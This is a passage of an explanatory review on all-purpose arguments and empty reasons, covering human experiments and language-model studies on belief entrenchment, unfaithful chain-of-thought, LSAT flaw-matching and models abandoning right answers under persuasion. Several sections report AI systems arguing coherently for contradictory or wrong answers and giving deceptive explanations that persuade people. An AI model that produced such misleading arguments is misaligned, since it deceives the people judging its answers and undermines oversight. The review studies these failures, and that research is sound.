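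"Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a standard example of a bad argument from ignorance. *Rational argument, rational inference*, a later review by Hahn, Harris and Oaksford, compares it with concluding that a book is on the library's shelves because the catalogue has no record of a loan. Both infer a claim from a lack of evidence against it. But a catalogue lists nearly all the books on loan. If it misses one in a hundred, and never lists a book that is on the shelf, a missing entry has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the book being on the shelf. We have no comparable way to find out about ghosts, so even if there were none, probably nobody would have proved it. The lack of proof is therefore very weak evidence that they exist.

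Hahn and Oaksford describe such cases with two properties of a test. Its *sensitivity* is how often it gives a positive result when there is something to find, and its *selectivity* is how often it gives a negative result when there isn't. Suppose a safety test detects 70% of toxic drugs and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. If a drug is equally likely to be toxic or safe before the test, a positive result makes it 93% likely to be toxic, while a negative result makes it 76% likely to be safe. Hahn and Oaksford argue that most clinical and psychological tests also have higher selectivity than sensitivity, which is why "we found harm" is usually a stronger argument than "we found no harm", though both are good arguments if the test is good.

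The critic that nearly always objects has the opposite profile, with a sensitivity of 98% and a selectivity of only 5%. A critic can easily achieve high sensitivity by objecting to everything, but if it made a fully general counterargument every time, its selectivity would be zero.

The same analysis applies to other fallacies. A slippery slope argument is stronger the more likely and the worse the feared outcome is. Hahn and Oaksford find it hard to believe that banning private automatic weapons would lead to a communist state. They also suppose that legalising cannabis would be equally likely to increase heroin use and listening to reggae, but only the increase in heroin use would be much of a reason against legalisation. A circular argument such as "God exists, because God exists" fails differently, because it is logically valid but nobody could become more confident of the conclusion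 by accepting the premise.

The last example shows why it helps to separate how convinced a listener ends up from how much an argument moved them. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises one listener's confidence in a claim from 50% to 75% and a more sceptical listener's from 10% to 25%. They can agree on how strong the argument is while still disagreeing about the claim.

This also limits what a substitution test can establish. The ghost argument and the library argument share a template, but the library argument is good. A "relevant difference" between two parallel arguments is one that changes the likelihood ratio. The library's records change it, so a critic would be wrong to reject the librarian's argument just because the ghost argument fails.

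Some evidence suggests that ordinary people's judgments follow this pattern. *Rational argument, rational inference* reports an experiment by Harris, Hsu and Madsen in which participants read five short dialogues. In four, one speaker opposed a policy because Hitler had introduced the same one, and in the fifth the speaker thought a film unsuitable for children because Hitler had liked it. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be, then estimated what share of bad policies and what share of good ones Hitler had been responsible for. Predictions calculated from these estimates accounted for 92% of the variation in the ratings between topics. The experiment covered only five topics. Because participants supplied both the ratings and the estimates, the result shows that their ratings were consistent with their own beliefs about Hitler, whether or not those beliefs were accurate.

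### Where the probabilities could come from

A judge rarely knows how often a model would have made the same argument for a false claim. Hahn and Oaksford discuss a more general objection, which they attribute to the argumentation theorists Walton and Ennis, that putting numbers on everyday premises demands a precision nobody has. They reply that probability estimates, like measurements of length, need only be as precise as their purpose requires. A judge can use five rough grades from "very unlikely" to "almost certain" and check whether the conclusion would change if the numbers were slightly different.

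This deals with imprecision but doesn't help a judge whose rough guess is badly wrong. A judge who thinks the critic objects to half of all right answers, when it objects to 95% of them, will put the chance that an answer is wrong at 66% after an objection, instead of 50.8%.

A better reply is that the judge can have the model argue for answers known to be right and for answers known to be wrong, and record how often the judge accepts each kind. If the judge accepts 80% of the arguments for right answers and 60% of those for wrong ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.33. A judge who starts at even odds should then be only 57% confident of an answer after finding the argument for it convincing. Alexander did something similar informally when he read rival cranks. He found every one convincing, but he knew that nearly all of their theories were false because they were incompatible.

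Counting rare events requires large samples. With 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, the critic would be silent on average about two of the wrong answers and five of the right ones, so a little bad luck could make silence look more common for wrong answers. More seriously, questions with known answers may be easier than the ones on which the judge needs help. An acceptance rate measured on school physics may make the judge look far more reliable than it would be in a dispute at the edge of research. The rate will also go out of date if developers train the persuader to win over that particular judge.

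### Measuring predictable changes of mind

Conservation of expected evidence allows one check that needs no answer key. If a reasoner uses evidence properly, nobody should be able to predict which way its belief will move from where the belief started. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement for language models. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value.) Across many questions, they fitted a straight line:

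change in belief = constant + M × starting belief + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves on average 6 percentage points further upward than one that starts at 20%. The researchers call a positive score *belief entrenchment*.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts from prediction sites, opinions posted to a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with no special instructions, with instructions to question their first opinion, or with instructions to argue only for that opinion. A separate model then read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

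With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the drift can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling a model to question itself made little difference overall, with an average score of 0.072, compared with 0.075 with no instruction.

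He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but the effect depends on the subject. In forecasting, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. For paper decisions, 13 of the 18 debate scores were higher than the matching scores for step-by-step reasoning.

In forecasting, predictions were less accurate when scores were further from zero, which suggests that the measure detects something harmful. The researchers did not establish the same link for paper decisions, and they suspect that acceptance is too noisy a standard of truth.

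A model that supports its first guess with reasons that would have suited any guess should get a positive score. But so should one that starts out too cautious and sensibly grows more confident, and the experiment did not distinguish between the two. A score of zero doesn't prove good judgment either, since a model that never changes its mind will also score zero. It is also not quite clear whose beliefs the score describes, because the model that read the reasoning was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The results therefore partly show how the reasoning would move a reader, which may be more useful to know in a study of persuasion.

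Errors in reading beliefs can also distort the score. If the reader happens to overstate a starting belief, the next reading will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen when nothing changed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, simulated a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings and got a score of −0.035. When they instead compared each change with an earlier reading, whose error was independent, the score was almost exactly zero. Such noise lowers scores, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

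With the correction in place, Akke and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they chose chemistry and biology experiments across ten rounds. All five had the opposite fault of overreacting to new results. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of data as after later ones. The models that entrenched had been reasoning without new data, which Akke and colleagues think explains the difference.

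## Experiments on whether people notice empty or all-purpose reasons

A listener who followed Bayes' rule would give no weight to a reason that the speaker could have offered for anything. Few experiments ask people directly whether a reason is like this. Most record what people do after hearing such a reason, but people can notice that a reason is empty and still comply.

### An empty excuse at the photocopier

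The best-known of these experiments took place at a university photocopier in New York. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach 120 people who were about to make copies and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request. Some also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everybody who wants a photocopier. The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. These are the numbers who agreed:

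| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people follow a script of agreeing to a favour if the request includes anything that resembles a reason. People start to pay attention to the reason's content when agreeing would inconvenience them.

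Popular accounts usually leave out the second half. A recent business book by the marketing professor Jonah Berger cites this experiment to present "because" as a magic word. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) reanalysed the experiment's table in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*. Over both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 11, so it could easily be chance. For small favours alone, the difference is 33 points with a standard error of 14, which looks like stronger evidence but amounts to only five people. The claim that empty reasons work for small favours and fail for large ones is even less certain, because that contrast has a standard error of 19 points.

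Re-tests have given mixed results. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, also sent experimenters to photocopiers, but varied the quality of their reasons. In the first study, with 82 people, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". If people needed only a statement in the form of a reason, the two should have worked equally well. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result either.

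Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, converted the re-tests to a common scale, the standardised difference *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individuals within them. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They knew of only one published direct replication, from 2009. In it, *d* was 0.67 for an empty reason over no reason and 0.69 for a real one, although its researchers had to exclude 34 of 163 participants. Folkes's reasons had a pooled effect of about zero. In two looser re-tests, the effects were between 0.15 and 0.43, and in one of them reasons helped slightly more with large requests than with small ones.

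Heino and colleagues also ran their own trial, in which they sent daily text messages to 280 Finnish students, most of them about 18, who had agreed to wear an activity monitor for a week. Half got a plain reminder, and the others got one that opened with a reason, such as "Because the data you gather is highly valued", which would suit any study. The two groups wore the monitors for almost the same time, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.3 in either direction. However, the reasons may have had little influence because the students had already agreed to wear the monitors.

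An empty reason therefore probably sometimes gets people to do a small favour. That is weak evidence about whether they notice that the reason is empty, because nobody asked the people at the photocopier what they thought of it. Someone with thirty pages to copy may let a stranger with five go first out of kindness, and "because I have to make copies" may sound more polite than a bare request.

### Empty explanations from an AI agent

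More recent experiments give people empty explanations that seem to come from a machine. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, recruited 189 Americans online and asked them to choose the best age for imaginary people to start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the best age. A third saw nothing else. Another third also read a useful explanation from an "AI agent", for example that this person will live a long time and so should file later for larger monthly payments. The remaining third read an empty one, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". With a different age, that sentence would have fitted any single person in the study.

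Participants then did ten more cases without help. Those who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none. So people learned nothing from the empty explanations. Yet participants were about as satisfied with the agent that gave them as with the useful one, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

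This result is weak evidence that people failed to notice the empty explanations. Two of the three statements behind the satisfaction score were about whether people had enjoyed the agent, and a person can enjoy an agent that explains nothing. On other statements, about whether the explanations had given helpful insight, the useful explanations scored somewhat higher, though the gap could have been chance (*p* = 0.09). Shymanski and colleagues could not show either that the two kinds differed on this score or that they were equal. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves. A language model would pad an empty explanation more fluently, which might make it harder to spot.

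People's actions may reflect the quality of an explanation even when their reported trust does not. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment in which users labelled items with advice from an automatic classifier. When the classifier was right 97% of the time, users reported the same trust whether its explanations were truthful or random, but they followed its advice more often when the explanations were truthful. When it was right 76% of the time, random explanations produced the most mistrust of any version. Visible mistakes may have prompted users to read the explanations more carefully, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

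Earlier studies that Shymanski and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, empty explanations raised trust in a system for recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. In another, meaningful and meaningless heat maps on images left users with clearly different levels of confidence. A third found that an empty explanation reduced uncertainty and raised trust when people thought it came from a human, but not when they thought it came from a machine. If that last result holds up, people may be less willing to accept empty explanations from machines than from other people.

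Explanations can also mislead without being empty. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the finding stated in its title. A deceptive explanation can be quite specific, so a reader good at spotting all-purpose reasons could still fall for it.

### When people look hard at an argument

The photocopier experiment suggested that people examine a reason when agreeing is inconvenient. Disagreement may also prompt scrutiny. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to test this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems and asked them to pick one of five answers to each and explain their choice. In a second round, participants saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument that the researchers said came from another participant. They could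 then change their answers.

For one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as a stranger's, and claimed that the participant's original answer had been a different one. This false original was the right answer if the participant had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if the participant had been right.

About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Of the 108 people in the analysis who had not noticed, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were fairly good at choosing which to reject, rejecting 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figures were 69% and 43%.

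These figures also show that a reader's acceptance of an argument is only weak evidence for its conclusion, even on problems that have a provable answer. In the first experiment, participants accepted 59% of the arguments for right answers and 34% of those for wrong ones, so an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Someone who started at even odds and learned only that a participant had accepted an argument should become 63% confident in its conclusion. In the second experiment, the figure is 65%.

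Writing the arguments had even less effect. In the second experiment, participants gave a quick intuitive answer, then wrote a justification and could change their answer. They changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When justifying a wrong answer, participants rarely noticed that there was no good reason for it.

The swap made the argument seem to come from somebody else, and it also made the argument oppose the answer that participants believed they had given. Trouche and colleagues put more weight on the disagreement. They cite older research in which people who agreed with a conclusion were worse at telling valid arguments for it from invalid ones, even when someone else had supplied the arguments. If they are right, readers are least likely to scrutinize an all-purpose argument when it supports what they already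 think, as it would when they ask a chatbot to explain why their own view is correct. The experiment did not include judges with no opinion yet, who fall somewhere between those who agree and those who disagree.

Discover Magazine's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* reasonably questioned whether everyone who missed the swap had been paying attention, since those who noticed it tended to have done well on the problems. But inattention alone would not explain why those who missed it rejected more of the arguments for wrong answers. A more serious problem is that participants who had been wrong were now shown the right answer labeled as their own. Some may have seen that it was right and rejected the other argument without finding a flaw in it. A judge who needs an AI's help with a question would not have the right answer for comparison.

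Distrusting a speaker is different from disagreeing with their conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's standing affects how much effort people put into understanding the reasons, but not how they judge those reasons once they have made the effort. In an experiment they report, people received equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to change how they evaluated the arguments. If the same is true when the source is a machine, telling readers that an AI wrote an argument might change how closely they read it, but it would not help them find the flaw.

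### Reasons that nobody can test

A person who is losing an argument can also retreat to a reason that no evidence could count against. *Why People "Fly from Facts"* (Campbell and Friesen, 2015) gives the example of a parent who cites a study linking vaccines to autism. When told that the study's author lost his medical licence and that later research found no link, the parent answers that parents still have the right to decide. That reply would work equally well for a parent who refused to use a car seat. It may be a good argument against compulsory vaccination, but it doesn't support the claim about autism.

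Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability*, proposed that people benefit from holding beliefs that nobody can test, and examined this idea in religion and politics. The four experiments had 575 participants in total, according to Friesen. In the first experiment, the researchers told some highly religious people that belief in God would always be untestable, and others that science might one day be able to investigate it. The first group then reported stronger belief.

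Another experiment concerned same-sex marriage and child-rearing. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people rated these as questions for evidence to settle when the facts supported their views, but saw them more as matters of opinion when the facts contradicted their views. Religious participants similarly gave reasons for their beliefs that were harder to test when facts threatened their worldview.

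Calling same-sex marriage a moral question can be legitimate. Many people on both sides would say it is a question of rights that studies of children could not settle. But the answer is suspicious here because it depended on which way the facts had gone. Someone who would have cited favourable evidence cannot fairly call unfavourable evidence irrelevant, for the same reason that Spee's judges could not fairly count both fear and calm as signs of witchcraft.

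These experiments do not show that people fail to recognise untestable reasons. In the religion experiment, the researchers told participants what was untestable, so they did not have to recognise it themselves. In the marriage experiment, participants shifted towards untestable reasons when they needed them, which suggests that they had some sense of which reasons were untestable. The experiments also concerned beliefs that people already cherished, so they do not show whether an untestable argument for something unfamiliar would persuade anyone.

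### Pointing out the trick

If people don't look for an all-purpose objection, someone else can point it out. Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, tested this in six online experiments with 1,773 participants, five on vaccination and one on climate change. In the vaccine version, a Mr Miller argues that nobody can expect people to have a vaccine until it is 100% safe. No medicine meets that standard, so the objection would rule out every vaccine.

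A second speaker, Mr Smith, then gave a *topic rebuttal*, a *technique rebuttal* or both, or was absent. In the topic rebuttal he gave facts about the vaccine, such as the independent laboratory checks on every batch. In the technique rebuttal he said Mr Miller was using an argument called "impossible expectation", since no treatment is free of risk, and he mentioned aspirin and heart surgery. The aspirin remark is a small parallel argument, because Mr Miller's standard would also rule out aspirin.

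The participants reported their attitude to vaccination (or to action on climate change) and what they intended to do, before and after the discussion. Mr Miller and his climate counterpart made both worse on average, and rebuttal reduced the damage. The effects below are in standard deviations, like *d*:

| | Effect on attitude | Effect on intention |
|---|---|---|
| Technique rebuttal | 0.31 | 0.31 |
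| Topic rebuttal | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Both together, compared with one alone | 0.14 (uncertain) | 0.09 (uncertain) |

An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who heard the technique rebuttal scored better than about 62% of those who did not. Schmid and Betsch emphasise that deniers use the same few techniques on every subject, so a speaker who has learned to expose them can reply without being an expert on each vaccine. In exploratory analyses, technique rebuttal helped most among American conservatives, whom the denier had swayed more than liberals.

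It is less clear whether the audience learned to see through the argument. In the first two experiments, Schmid and Betsch asked participants how persuasive or strong Mr Miller's case was. They found no evidence that technique rebuttal lowered these ratings, although with 112 and 164 participants they could have missed a modest drop. If people had recognised that the objection would rule out aspirin, they should have thought less of it. Hearing a calm and well-informed opponent may instead have reassured them, which would also explain why facts worked about as well.

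This is hard to settle because Schmid and Betsch compared everyone who heard a technique rebuttal with everyone who did not, including people who heard no reply. Some of the 0.31 therefore probably comes from hearing any reply at all. In the first two experiments, the technique rebuttal also ended with a fact about the topic, that the disease is far riskier than the vaccine.

They removed that sentence for the third experiment and had Mr Smith conclude that Mr Miller's claims were "not tenable". The technique rebuttal then worked less well, and participants who heard it alone rated Mr Smith's character more negatively than those who heard the other rebuttals did. Schmid and Betsch suspected that the new ending sounded too dismissive, so in the fourth experiment they replaced it with a friendly recommendation of the vaccine. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it afterwards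 and did not compare the two endings in a single experiment.

Parallel arguments carry the same risk. Communication researchers call an absurd parallel in a reply a *rebuttal analogy*, and treat it as a social attack as well as an argument. Someone who says "By that logic we should ban aspirin" is arguing that Mr Miller's reasoning fails, and also suggesting to everyone listening that he is a bit of a fool. Some listeners will enjoy this and others will sympathise with him. Schmid and Betsch never varied the aspirin remark on its own, so we can't tell from their results whether it helped Mr Smith's case or contributed to the impression that he was unpleasant.

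Mr Smith was also right every time, so listeners could have learned only that the person who names a fallacy usually wins. If a critic asked only for ordinary trial results on a badly tested drug, the drug company could use Mr Smith's reply and say that this was another impossible expectation and that even aspirin has side effects. Listeners who had learned to recognise the template would notice that the critic had not asked for perfect safety, but the others would side with the company.

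## Tests of whether language models recognise and resist such arguments

The people who listened to Mr Smith never had to find Mr Miller's mistake again in an argument about something else. The Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American entrance exam, has questions that require this. A "match flaws" question presents a faulty argument and asks which of several others has the same fault. Here is an invented one:

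Every bus on route 9 is old. This bus is old, so it must be on route 9. Which of these arguments contains the same flaw?

- A. Every bus on route 9 is old. This bus is on route 9, so it must be old.
- B. Every oak in the park is tall. This tree is tall, so it must be an oak.
- C. The last three trees we measured were tall, so the next one will be tall too.
- D. Every oak in the park is tall and no birch is. This tree is tall, so it isn't a birch.

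The answer is B, because the tree might be a tall beech, just as the bus might be an old one from another route. Options A and D are valid, although A repeats nearly every word of the original. Option C is weak for a different reason. The right answer is a parallel argument, except that its conclusion need not be plainly false. So a model that does well on these questions can at least tell when two arguments share a faulty template.

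### Scores on match-flaws questions

*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 logical reasoning questions, most of them from past LSATs and the GMAT, the equivalent exam for business schools. Of the 1,000 questions reserved for testing models, about 31 are match-flaws questions.

Their example shows how subtle such flaws can be. A museum's night guard maintains that the thieves who stole a portrait did not enter at or above ground level, so they must have come in from below. The elimination is valid, and the flaw is treating the guard's word as fact. In the matching answer, a shop's competitors claim that it neither made a profit nor broke even on some shirts, so customers must have bought them for less than they cost the shop. In another option, an insecticide is safe for humans and pets, and therefore supposedly for deer. That argument is also bad, but it has a different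 flaw, so a reader who chose it only because something was wrong with it would be incorrect.

Early language models did poorly. *PathReasoner* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports results on 31 match-flaws questions. RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, got 14 right (45%), as did a later system called Logiformer. The paper's own system got 18 right (58%). Guessing would give 25%. The paper's system did better on questions that ask for an argument with the same structure, whether or not the structure is faulty, getting 25 out of 30 right.

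Even 45% may overstate how well RoBERTa-large follows arguments. When Yu and colleagues gave it the answer options without the argument or question, it still chose correctly 43% of the time across all question types. Exam writers have habits, such as making the right option slightly longer, that a model can learn without following any argument. Ten graduate students, who answered ten questions each, averaged 63%.

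Leading language models now answer nearly all LSAT logical reasoning questions correctly. *From LSAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system that scored 56.8% on the whole LSAT, about as well as the median human. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested five leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. They correctly answered between 94% and 100% of 50 logical reasoning questions from an exam published after their training data ended, so they could not have memorised the answers. On 633 older questions, they scored about 98% or 99%.

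These scores cover all types of logical reasoning question, but they are high enough to make a serious weakness on match-flaws questions unlikely. If that type is as common in the older exams as in ReClor, it made up about 20 of the 633 questions. GPT-5 missed only six questions in total, so even if all six were match-flaws questions, it got about 70% of that type right, which is better than any of the earlier systems. On the new exam, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 50 questions correctly, including any on match flaws.

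Ku also found that turning off the reasoning that models write before they answer lowered GPT-5's score on the 50 new questions from 98% to 92% and Claude Opus 4's from 98% to 88%. Two much smaller models, trained by their developer to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, wrote out their thoughts in the same style but got only about half of the questions right. A small model used as a stand-in for a judge who knows less than the AI is therefore likely to miss many shared flaws.

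Exam takers also skip the hardest part, because they are told that the argument is flawed and are given a finished parallel argument as one of the options. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has to suspect a flaw without being told there is one, and then think of the parallel.

### When only the content changes

A model that has learned a template should apply it equally well whatever its content. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tests this with puzzles about witnesses. The rule is to believe a witness unless there is testimony that the witness is lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says Alice is lying, one should not believe that the train is late. If Charlie then says Bob is lying, Alice becomes credible again.

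A program filled in the puzzles from lists of 474 names and 90 statements, and each chain had 1 to 25 witnesses. The correct answer is yes when the number of witnesses is odd. GPT-4o-mini got 54% of the puzzles right, barely more than the 52% it would have scored by always answering yes. The stronger models of early 2025 also made obvious mistakes, some on short puzzles. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, made mistakes on the complicated puzzles.

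All these models are older than the ones Ku tested, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful, because a model can't have memorised a puzzle that a program has just generated. It is also close to a substitution test, since the structure stays fixed while the subject changes. But unlike almost all real arguments, the puzzles state their rule at the top.

### Naming the fallacy

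Another way to test recognition is to have a model name the fallacy. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, used five collections of arguments, from sources such as news articles and educational materials, with 29 kinds of fallacy between them. Their idea was to have a model think around the argument before classifying it:

1. A model writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of its reasoning, and a statement of its goal.
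2. It turns each of the three into a question about the text.
3. It classifies the fallacy with the help of each question separately, and the researchers record how confident it is.
4. It classifies the fallacy again after seeing all three questions, ranked by those confidence scores.

With this method, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% to 84% on arguments from a dialogue game, and from 18% to 78% on news about climate change. On LOGIC, a collection of educational examples covering 13 kinds of fallacy, it rose only from 40% to 49%. The questions based on explanations helped most overall, and those based on counterarguments helped least.

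That ranking doesn't necessarily count against the substitution test, because the test uses parallel arguments rather than counterarguments. One of the examples from Jeong and colleagues is "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks". A counterargument could point out that some girls prefer tea, which is a reason to doubt the conclusion but doesn't reveal what kind of mistake the speaker made. They did not have the models write parallel arguments, so their results leave open whether these would help more.

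The same example shows why naming a fallacy is a poor measure of whether a model can spot an argument that proves too much. The Starbucks argument is labelled "faulty generalization", but "Annie must need oxygen because all girls need oxygen" has the same form and is a good argument. The Starbucks argument fails because its premise is false, so a model can choose the correct label using facts about coffee drinkers, without analysing the argument's form.

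The task also partly involves learning how particular annotators used particular labels. RoBERTa-base, a small model that Jeong and colleagues trained on labelled examples, scored 80% on LOGIC, far above GPT-4's 49%, even though it is not the better reasoner. LOGIC contains no sound arguments, so a classifier that calls everything some kind of fallacy loses no points for it, whereas the other four collections include a "no fallacy" label. The large models in this study were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and some Llama models, all much less capable than the models that now do so well on the LSAT.

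### Producing arguments for either answer

Before large language models, a debating program needed a stock of arguments. In 2019 Matan Orbach and colleagues at IBM published *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal*, a collection of replies that such a program could use on many motions. The program would listen to a speech, identify which general claims from a list the speaker had made, and respond with the rebuttal stored for that claim.

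Suppose a speaker proposes a ban to protect people. A general-purpose reply is that bans drive things underground. This reply fits a debate about lead paint as well as one about alcohol, even though hardly anyone buys smuggled lead paint. It is not a fully general counterargument, because it only answers people who want to ban something. But the program could make it without knowing anything about paint, as the project intended, and a listener impressed by it would learn nothing about the subject.

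Current models can argue for a wrong answer without being asked to. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions in separate conversations, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Unless the two are the same size, exactly one answer should be yes. Models sometimes said yes to both or no to both, and gave coherent-looking reasons each time. This happened with 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

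A reader who saw only one of these conversations would find a sensible case for its answer, and would need the other to see that the model argues just as sensibly for the opposite answer. The two cases may cite different facts, as in the experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues, so the arguments need not be reversible. Either way, a judge can catch the contradiction by also asking the question in reverse. Like the Martingale Score, this check needs no answer key. It won't catch a model that is consistently wrong, and many questions have no natural reversal.

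### Giving up a right answer

A model that can spot a flaw in an argument during an exam may still be persuaded by an argument with the same flaw in a conversation. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandon a right answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. It used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test that covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law.

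First they instructed a model to write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for each wrong option. In a fresh session, the same model answered the question. If it was right, the researchers told it that "this reasoning supports another choice as correct", showed it one of the arguments and asked the question again. The flip rate is the share of these right answers that the model then gave up. In a second version, they added that the model itself had produced the reasoning in an earlier session. These are the flip rates:

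| | One sentence | Ten sentences | All lengths | All lengths, attributed to the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6% | 79.3% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4% | 71.9% | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.3% | 45.8% | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.1% | 21.3% | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.4% | 20.7% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
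| Qwen3.5-35B | 19.1% | 15.7% | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B abandoned almost all of its correct answers, and even the most resistant model abandoned more than one in six. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but size doesn't explain the differences between families. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned correct answers nearly twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B, which is about an eighth of its size.

Argument length made little difference. Averaged over the seven models, the flip rate was 48.4% with one-sentence arguments and 50.2% with ten-sentence arguments. Only the two smaller Qwen models became clearly easier to persuade as the arguments got longer. If the models had been weighing the reasons, ten sentences should usually have had a different effect from one. Perhaps a single sentence already contained the best point, or perhaps many of the flips came from learning that there was a case for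 another answer.

If the second explanation is right, the models were making a mistake. GPT-5.1 refused only 0.1% of the requests to argue for a wrong option, so the existence of an argument was almost no evidence that the option was correct. But the models didn't know that the researchers had requested the arguments, and in ordinary life someone who gives a reason for a different answer often has a point.

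The note about the model's own earlier reasoning raised flip rates by 7.1 percentage points on average, and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. Nikeghbal and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to stay consistent with oneself. The note may also have misled the models. They were told that they had produced the reasoning "when you were asked the same question", but not that they had been instructed to defend a particular wrong option. A model that had really reached a different answer on an earlier attempt would have a fair reason to doubt its present one. Some of the extra flips may therefore be sensible reactions to false information.

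Some of the ordinary flips may also be sensible. On a test with four options, a model will get some questions right by luck, and there is no good reason for it to stick to a lucky guess. The models' first answers were more hedged when they later flipped, which fits this explanation. But guessing can't account for much of Llama-3.1-8B's 97%, since it gave up nearly all its correct answers.

Flip rates varied widely by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in "moral disputes", averaged over models and conditions. Eight of the ten subjects with the lowest rates were in science, technology or mathematics. A model can redo a sum and see that an argument against its answer is wrong, but in ethics or law it has less to check the argument against, and the official answer may itself be open to dispute. This is a problem for oversight, because people will most want help from AI arguments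 on questions where no such check is available.

### Writing a bad argument and withstanding one

A model that refuses to argue for a falsehood can still be easy to persuade of one. Llama-3.1-8B refused 41% of the requests to defend a wrong option, more than any other model, and was also the easiest to persuade. GPT-5.1 hardly ever refused and was among the hardest to persuade. Knowing the answer also made little difference to how often a model refused. No model's refusal rate differed by more than about six percentage points between the questions it got right and those it got wrong.

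Nikeghbal and colleagues also challenged each model with ten-sentence arguments that the other models had written. These worked about as well as the model's own arguments, with an average flip rate of 48.6% compared with 50.2%. Which model was being challenged accounted for 77% of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument accounted for 12%. GPT-5.1, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B were the hardest models to mislead and also wrote the most effective arguments, each flipping the other models at least 57% of the time. Arguments by Llama-3.1-8B flipped other models 24% of the time.

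For each question, the researchers then picked the argument that had flipped the most models, and called the resulting set MaxFlip. It raised the average flip rate from 50.2% to 61.5%, and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 45.8% to 69.4%. GPT-5.1's rate rose only from 21.3% to 23.6%, which could be chance. These increases are partly a product of the selection, because the arguments were tested on the same models used to choose them. Finding out whether the arguments are unusually persuasive in general would require testing them on a model that played no part in the selection.

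### What a flip rate leaves out

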